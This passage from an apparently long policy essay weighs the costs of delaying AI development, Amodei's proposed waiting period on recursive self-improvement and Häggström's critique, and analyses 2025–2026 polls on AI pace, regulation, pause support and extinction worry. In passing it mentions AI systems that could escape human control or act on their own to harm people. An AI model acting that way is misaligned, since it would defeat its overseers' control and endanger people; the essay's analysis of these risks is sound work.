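But criminals can adopt a new tool without the approvals a hospital needs. AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. Amodei writes that models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. If models are helping to build better models, capabilities could improve quickly even while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Resilience also depends on recovering from failures and learning from them, so it is a poor plan for a disaster that nobody survives. Someone who takes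 that possibility seriously will want some restrictions in addition to better defenses.

### Lost benefits and China

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose AI will eventually save a million people a year by finding new treatments. A two-month delay would then lead to about 167,000 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 48,000. A ten-year pause would lead to 10 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one in 800 to prevent more deaths than it caused.

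Nobody can measure the effect of a delay that precisely. With stakes this high, people can justify almost any delay by assuming it helps a little. Hopster's plausibility requirement is useful here too. Advocates of a delay should be able to explain what researchers would do with the time, such as which tests they would run, and why this would make a disaster less likely.

The argument about China is that a slowdown might not even reduce the danger. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued, the world would face similar risks from developers whom American voters cannot influence, and the United States might lose its best means of defense. If half the harm in the worked example came from abroad, a national rule could prevent only the other half, and the thresholds would rise from 2% to 4% and from 17% to 29%. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may have to choose between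 safety measures and progress, particularly if they think others are not taking similar precautions.

This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against incident reports or better hospital security, which would hardly slow American companies down. A two-month test takes two months off whatever lead they have, so a country that is far ahead can run one and stay ahead. Beijing also has its own reasons to fear a system that escapes human control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries.

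He opposes a pause because of China and the lost benefits, and because he believes companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and he suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

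The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. The legal wait that Amodei proposes would add a year or more.

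Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Häggström thinks a driver who cannot see the edge should stop the car first.

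## What surveys show people want, and how firmly

### The pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a probability survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, well before the September alarm. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right, and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, soon after the alarm. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly.

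The two figures look almost the same, but Pew recorded "not sure" as an answer and AP-NORC apparently did not. AP-NORC's other answers were 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported, which leaves only about 1% without an opinion. Among the people in Pew's survey who did choose a speed, the share who thought AI was too fast was

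63 / (100 − 16) = 75%

The first comparison suggests that the alarm changed almost nothing. The second suggests that worry about the pace fell by 11 points while AI researchers were warning of extinction. Neither conclusion is safe, because Pew's result could have been anywhere from 63% to 79% if it had made the unsure people choose.

Two polls by YouGov, which surveys a panel of online volunteers, show how much the answer options can matter. In a poll from May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, and the three possible answers added up to 100%. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question and 65% said "too quickly", but 12% gave none of the three answers. Leaving those people out raises the 65% to 74%, close to the earlier figure, so the six-point drop probably doesn't reflect a fall in worry.

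RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites another poll, which Fox News conducted in January.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Other or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose a speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% | RealClearPolling |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% | Pew Research Center |
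| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% | YouGov |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% | YouGov |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% | Ortutay and Sanders |

The adjusted figures already ranged from 60% to 75% before September, so differences between pollsters are at least as large as any effect the alarm is likely to have had. AP-NORC, for example, asked about AI in the United States, which may have reminded some people of competition with China. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after.

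### Before and after September

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has asked Americans several times which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. According to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The share rose about half a point a month until August, then about five points a month. With samples of about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, so the 10-point rise from August to October is almost certainly real. Its timing fits the September alarm, although the election campaign and local fights over data centers were also drawing attention to AI.

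People's views on policy changed less. In October, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator reported figures only for those two months, so it is unclear how much of the rise came after the September warnings. AI's salience tripled over the same ten months. The alarm seems mainly to have made AI more important to people, most of whom already wanted more rules.

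General anxiety had also been fairly steady before the alarm. The share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### More regulation of what?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of both parties said "too little", as did 43% of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. Navigator similarly found that 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation. Wanting more regulation is therefore a poor sign that someone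 dislikes AI.

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question in June and July, 68% said "too little". The reported design effect of 1.67 means that weighting made the 1,320 interviews about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample, which raised the margin of error from about 2.7 points to 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the change between the two surveys ran from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7, so opinion may not have moved.

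Other pollsters find large majorities too. In April 2025, 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% thought so in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

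Americans worry about many different effects of AI. In Annenberg's two surveys, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. But 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. None of these questions was about a specific law.

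Navigator asked people to choose their two greatest concerns, and 44% chose safety and security. That answer covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it grouped people worried about phone scams with people worried about extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said its September poll showed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

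How much regulation people want also depends on how much they think already exists. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, before the EU passed its AI Act. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the planned EU rules adequate, and on which party they intended to vote for. Someone who wrongly believes that AI companies have no legal duties may ask for more regulation when the rules they want are already law.

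### Asking about extinction

In September, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The commentator Josh Hammer cited this result as evidence of panic. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, in the middle of the alarm. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%.

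Other questions about extinction have produced very different results. In the poll that ended on June 1, YouGov showed people a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. In March, when YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were at least somewhat concerned. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

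| Subject of the question | Published or conducted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would kill everyone | May 29–June 1 | 22% agree |
| A technology will end the human race | March | 41% concerned |
| Advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 13–15 | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| AI as a potential threat to human survival | September 30 | 73% concerned |

The alarm may explain part of the difference, since the two highest figures come from September. But one person could give all of these answers without changing her mind. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity, she may call the risk moderate and say it concerns her. She should still reject the claim that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. To find out how likely people think extinction is, a government would have to ask them for a number, and the answers would probably be unreliable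 too, since many people have trouble with small probabilities.

People's strongest answers about the danger of AI also don't match their priorities for government. In mid-September, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty that AI would destroy humanity, but in the same month only 16% put AI among the five issues the government should focus on. People might think the danger is far off, or that politicians can do nothing about it. Some may also have chosen "almost certain" to express strong disapproval of AI rather than to make a forecast.

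Concern about extinction is becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. If this trend continues, politicians may treat AI safety as one party's cause, even though majorities of both parties still want more regulation.

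### Slow down, pause or stop

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Support for a pause depends on what the alternative is. In the Politico poll, 48% of respondents chose the position that AI is "good enough" and that development should be paused to reduce risks, while 31% chose the position that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. A pause was clearly more popular than carrying on, but it fell short of a majority because about a fifth of respondents chose neither.

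The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a six-month pause in 2023, got a higher figure in a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The phrase "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound reasonable without indicating that proof might take decades or never arrive. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents supported both developing AI slowly and pausing it immediately. They may have thought of a pause as a brief interruption, or been willing to support anything that sounded careful.

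### Choosing between safety and innovation

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between goals they could all support in an ordinary poll, such as safety, innovation and low taxes. Researchers describe two options, varying several features at random, and ask people which they prefer. A car maker might show one customer a cheap red car and an expensive blue one, and the next customer a cheap blue car and an expensive red one. After thousands of choices, the researchers can work out how much each feature matters, because the random variation lets them separate the effect of price from that of color.

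Lundgren and Tallberg used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal could aim to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", be written by government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. Before each group of questions, people read a short text that described benefits and risks at similar length.

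Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Half of all the proposals had that aim, so people chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones. This understates their preference, because in about three pairs out of seven both proposals had the same aim, and people then had to decide on other grounds. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed,

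(3/7) × 50% + (4/7) × *x* = 56%

which gives an *x* of about 60%. When people had to choose, safety beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40. That is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than the eight in ten Americans who call human control of AI highly important when nothing competes with it.

People also preferred government authority to company authority and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large. Even the less popular types of proposal got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people generally preferred some regulation to none.

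Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, but people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly. Elites, whom Lundgren and Tallberg define as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, favored it less strongly than others. Most legislators and senior officials belong to this group. If they judge public opinion by their friends and colleagues, they will probably underestimate how much caution voters want.

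The experiment has important limits. Its participants came from online panels, which leave out people without internet access, a large group in India and South Africa. The proposals did not differ in how soon they would take effect, so the results show which aim people prefer but not whether they would accept a worse law to get it sooner. "Innovation" is also abstract, and people might have chosen differently if the alternative to safety had been getting a cancer treatment five years earlier.

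### Britain, the European Union and Asia

The preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa and modest in India. In China the estimate was in the same direction, but its p-value was 0.072, so a result at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time even if Chinese respondents had no preference. Researchers usually require this figure to be below 5%.

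Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and Americans. They also preferred national rules to international ones, and government authority to company authority. Indians had no clear preference between governments and companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Someone who wants the state to control AI may also want the state to promote it, so support for regulation is not a reliable measure of support for caution.

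Anxiety varies even more between countries. *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, found that 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks.

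In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024. They reported in March 2025 that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier, and that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the EU, a Eurobarometer survey conducted in spring 2024 and published in February 2025 found that 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

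All of these surveys came before the September alarm, and their questions differ too much to rank countries on how quickly people want laws. They do show that Americans are unusually worried. A global rule based on American opinion would poorly match opinion in South Korea, where far fewer people are mainly concerned. A Chinese or Indian government that put innovation first would be defying its public less clearly than an American government would.

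### Questions that name a cost

A preference is firmer if people keep it after hearing its possible downsides. Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the US lead. A majority chose stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

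In the same firm's earlier survey, in March 2025, a majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. So people care about the race with China, but most give it up when they have to choose. This agrees with AP-NORC's finding that slightly fewer than half of Americans consider competing with China an extremely or very important aim of AI policy.

The wording of such questions still matters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" makes the first option sound better. Someone who wanted two months of safety tests and someone who wanted a ten-year halt could both have chosen it.

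The loss described in the Change Research question was also remote, since "potentially" losing a technological lead takes nothing away from voters this year. A harder test would be to ask them whether they would accept a more expensive chatbot, a slower search for new drugs or a cut in their pension funds. In YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1, 65% agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. At least 30% of the sample must have held both views. These people expect to gain something from AI, and nobody has asked them how much of that gain they would give up for a slower pace.

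### How high AI ranks

In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. In August, only 11% of Americans put AI among their top five issues in a Navigator survey. These results are compatible because people can call any number of problems urgent but can put only five in their top five, and most people have problems that seem more immediate than AI. By October, 21% chose AI, the same level as crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care.

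AI came last in the poll for Alex Bores's organization that Gold reported, but people can rank an issue low and still sincerely want it regulated. Few people would list aviation safety among their top five issues, but the public would be furious if the government stopped inspecting aircraft.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Philip Converse's interviews from the 1950s suggested that many people make up their opinions on the spot. Annenberg's surveys allow a similar check, because 1,241 people took part in both the spring and the summer. For some questions, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers. A correlation of 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second, and 1 would mean it predicted the second perfectly.

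People's answers about AI's expected effect on the country over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. The correlation was 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, so their forecasts were about as stable as their reports of their own behavior. A correlation of 0.64 is far from perfect, but random answers would not produce it. It excludes people who were unsure about AI's effect in either survey, though, so it makes the public look somewhat more settled than it is.

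The correlation for building data centers nearby was lower, at 0.55, partly because many people really were changing their minds. Opinion can move quickly once a subject becomes concrete and local. Opposition to nearby data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, well beyond what chance would explain.

Annenberg did not publish a correlation for the question on regulation, so although the overall result barely changed, people may have switched answers in opposite directions. The best evidence that the demand is real is that heavy users of AI share it. In the summer survey, 63% of people who used AI many times a month or almost every day said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. If the demand came from people who had never thought about AI, we would expect fewer heavy users to share it.

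### Who paid for the poll

Organizations that pay for polls can choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. Several of those behind these surveys have political aims. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, Navigator advises progressives on messaging, and Bores wants stricter laws.

Sponsorship does not always push results in the expected direction, though. Respondents to Bores's poll ranked AI last, and only about half thought it was moving too fast, the lowest share in any recent poll. An advocate who wanted to exaggerate public demand would be unlikely to choose those findings. Fox News, whose audience is largely conservative, found that eight in ten voters favored caution. When Fox News, a university and a progressive group all find a majority on the same side, the sponsors' politics are unlikely to have created it.

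Advocacy groups' influence on poll results is harder to rule out for bolder proposals. The claim that nearly two-thirds of Americans support an immediate pause comes from a single advocacy group, and Politico's more balanced question found 48% support. Officials should therefore give more weight to the general demand for regulation than to support for any measure that only its advocates have asked about.

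### Regulation by a government people distrust

Many Americans who want more AI regulation doubt that their government can do it well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

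People can want regulation from a government they distrust without contradicting themselves, just as a tenant who considers his landlord lazy still wants him to fix the boiler. They may also distrust the government because they think it has done too little, which is itself a reason to want regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for AI regulation, and Americans in their experiment preferred government authorities to technology firms.

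Some of the distrust concerns the people currently in office. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But on AI, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither.

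Navigator let respondents name up to three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

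These answers can help lawmakers design a law. Outside audits and published test results would suit people who want action but distrust officials, because they would not have to take the government's word about what a company had done. A law that gave one official wide power to approve or forbid models would depend on confidence that most people lack. But independent experts cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, so the government would still have to enforce the rules. Setting up a trusted agency could also take longer than giving new powers to a distrusted one.

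### What a government can infer about speed

The most common question, whether AI is advancing too fast, is about the pace of development rather than the pace of government action. Someone who says yes might want companies to slow down, legislators to hurry up, or both. Annenberg's question about "too little" regulation measures how much regulation people want, but not how soon they want it. The Fox News question about urgency comes closest to measuring how fast people want the government to act, but it did not offer a choice between a quick law and a slower, better one.

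Still, few American voters would object to modest safety rules on principle, since only about one in ten say there is too much regulation or want less of it. Majorities already wanted more rules before the September alarm, so a legislator who acts on this demand is not simply reacting to a sudden scare. "The public is not ready" would also be a poor excuse for delaying incident reports or outside tests.

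The case for a pause is much weaker, because about half the public supports one when pollsters mention the benefits of continuing AI development. Officials also can't use these surveys to decide whether a law should come this spring or next year.

A better survey could fill part of this gap. Researchers could run another conjoint experiment with proposals that varied in when they took effect (within six months or within three years) and what they did (only require reports or limit what companies could build), each with a stated cost. If people chose the earlier date even when specialists warned that the law would contain more mistakes, a government would have evidence that voters wanted speed. Governments now know that voters want more caution from companies and more rules from the state, but not how much voters would give up to get either sooner.

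## Where the worry comes from and whether it tracks the danger

The value of public worry as evidence of AI's dangers depends partly on its source. A radiologist who has watched a program misread scans has learned something about AI itself, while her neighbor may only have read headlines about extinction.

### AI in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the release to 842 a month after it.

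A program then labeled the sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles linking AI to danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because the sites published more AI news overall.

Articles also mentioned AI about a third more often after the release, which gave each article more chances to receive a danger label. Danger labels as a share of all labels, a measure that avoids this problem, rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. Two readers checked 400 of the danger sentences by hand, half from each period, and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped fight a danger. Much of the change came from sentences about specific abuses such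 as fraud, but sentences about vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

Extinction was a fairly small part of this coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risk came fifth out of six categories, ahead of environmental risk. The proportions varied with the political leaning of the news outlet. The sample leaves out many articles behind paywalls. It also ends almost two years before the September 2026 alarm, so extinction may well rank higher now.

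News stories also give readers a frame, a way of interpreting a subject that emphasizes some aspects of it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They found competing frames about how developers create AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up. After a break-in, someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably blame the people who ran the program, while someone who thinks of it as a mind may fear the program itself.

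These studies do not show that the news made people worry. Editors may print more warnings because anxious readers click on them. One event can also affect both journalists and the public. For example, ChatGPT gave reporters a story and teachers a reason to worry about cheating, whether or not they read the news. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. News coverage could have contributed to that rise, but millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time in those months.

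### What alarming headlines do

Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning what people read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

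People who read five alarming stories in a row about existential threats rated AI as only modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their concern about present harms did not fall, and their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase may be due to chance. Participants still considered harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than a catastrophe.

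One result from the May experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about three false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. The result did not reappear in June, with a larger sample.

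The experiments show that news can cause some worry, but not how long the worry lasts or what happens when people hear the same warning for weeks from newspapers, friends and politicians.

### Does extinction talk distract?

Three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe such warnings miss real risks, such as economic or social destabilization. A 2023 *Nature* editorial had already called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

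Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the claim as it applies to individuals, who can worry about extinction and fraud at the same time. Institutions face a stricter limit. If a legislative committee spends six of its ten days of AI hearings on extinction, it has four left for everything else, however much its members care about jobs.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into two steps. Talk of extinction would first have to cause something, such as more investment in AI or more political influence for technology executives, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper points out that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply and also increased concern about existential risk. But it accepts that executives could distract from present harms if they talked only about future systems while resisting regulation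 of current ones.

A better test would compare how many hearings, bills and enforcement staff governments devoted to present harms before and after September 2026. If extinction talk distracts institutions, those numbers should have fallen, or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. Senator John Hickenlooper's letter after the midterms is slight evidence against distraction, because he put entry-level jobs and energy bills alongside loss of control.

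### An evening at Harvard

A live discussion might change minds more than a few headlines do. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared survey answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

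The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median, which is the middle person's answer, could only stay the same or move by at least one whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

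The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room where agreement seemed expected. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and Soares had an interest in the result as both speaker and co-author. The study suggests that an hour of argument can persuade interested newcomers, but it doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate, since a skilled speaker on the other side might have lowered them by just as much.

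### Jobs, distrust and warnings from inside

People also worry about AI for reasons closer to their own lives. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that concern about jobs crosses party lines. But Americans also told CBS News that they were optimistic about scientific advances in AI.

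Using AI does not seem to remove the worry. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These answers are compatible, since a translator, for example, may fear for her income because she finds a chatbot very useful.

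Distrust of companies can increase worry even when people learn nothing new about the technology. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". Her worry is sensible, because the danger from a powerful model depends partly on how carefully its maker tests and guards it.

Some of the strongest warnings come from the companies' own staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Coxon's September warning had received 24.1 million views (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic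 researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) replied that everyone telling this story is selling something. This objection is weak against someone like Coxon, who gave up his job, but stronger against executives who would benefit if investors believed their products were powerful enough to end the world. Coxon wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press.

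If people worry because AI researchers have warned them, their worry adds almost no evidence beyond the original warnings. Worry about jobs can add new evidence, because truck drivers and translators know things about their work that AI researchers do not.

### Experts and the public

Experts are generally less worried than the public. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts it had found through AI conferences. It published the results in April 2025.

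| Pew question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

The two groups agreed about regulation even though they disagreed about almost everything else.

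In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. When judging a scenario overall, they also gave risks less weight relative to benefits. The groups mostly agreed about AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but they disagreed about AI deciding court cases and making political decisions.

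Better information would not settle all of this, since a person may understand how an AI judge would work and still want a human to decide her case. Experts' views are also open to bias, because people who expect a technology to do great harm are less likely to build a career on it, and people who do build a career on it depend on its success. More knowledge does not always reduce worry, either. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier.

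Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers they analyzed mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0%, and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together, these three topics and existential risk account for at most 10.4% of the answers, about the same share as malicious use.

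This is good evidence that most researchers did not have extinction foremost in their minds, but it does little to show that they considered the risk negligible. A homeowner may worry most about her mortgage and still think a fire is likely enough to insure against.

Researchers' views may also have changed since these surveys. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If that result is representative, researchers are now fairly close to the public on how fast AI should develop, even if they expect more benefits from it than the public does.

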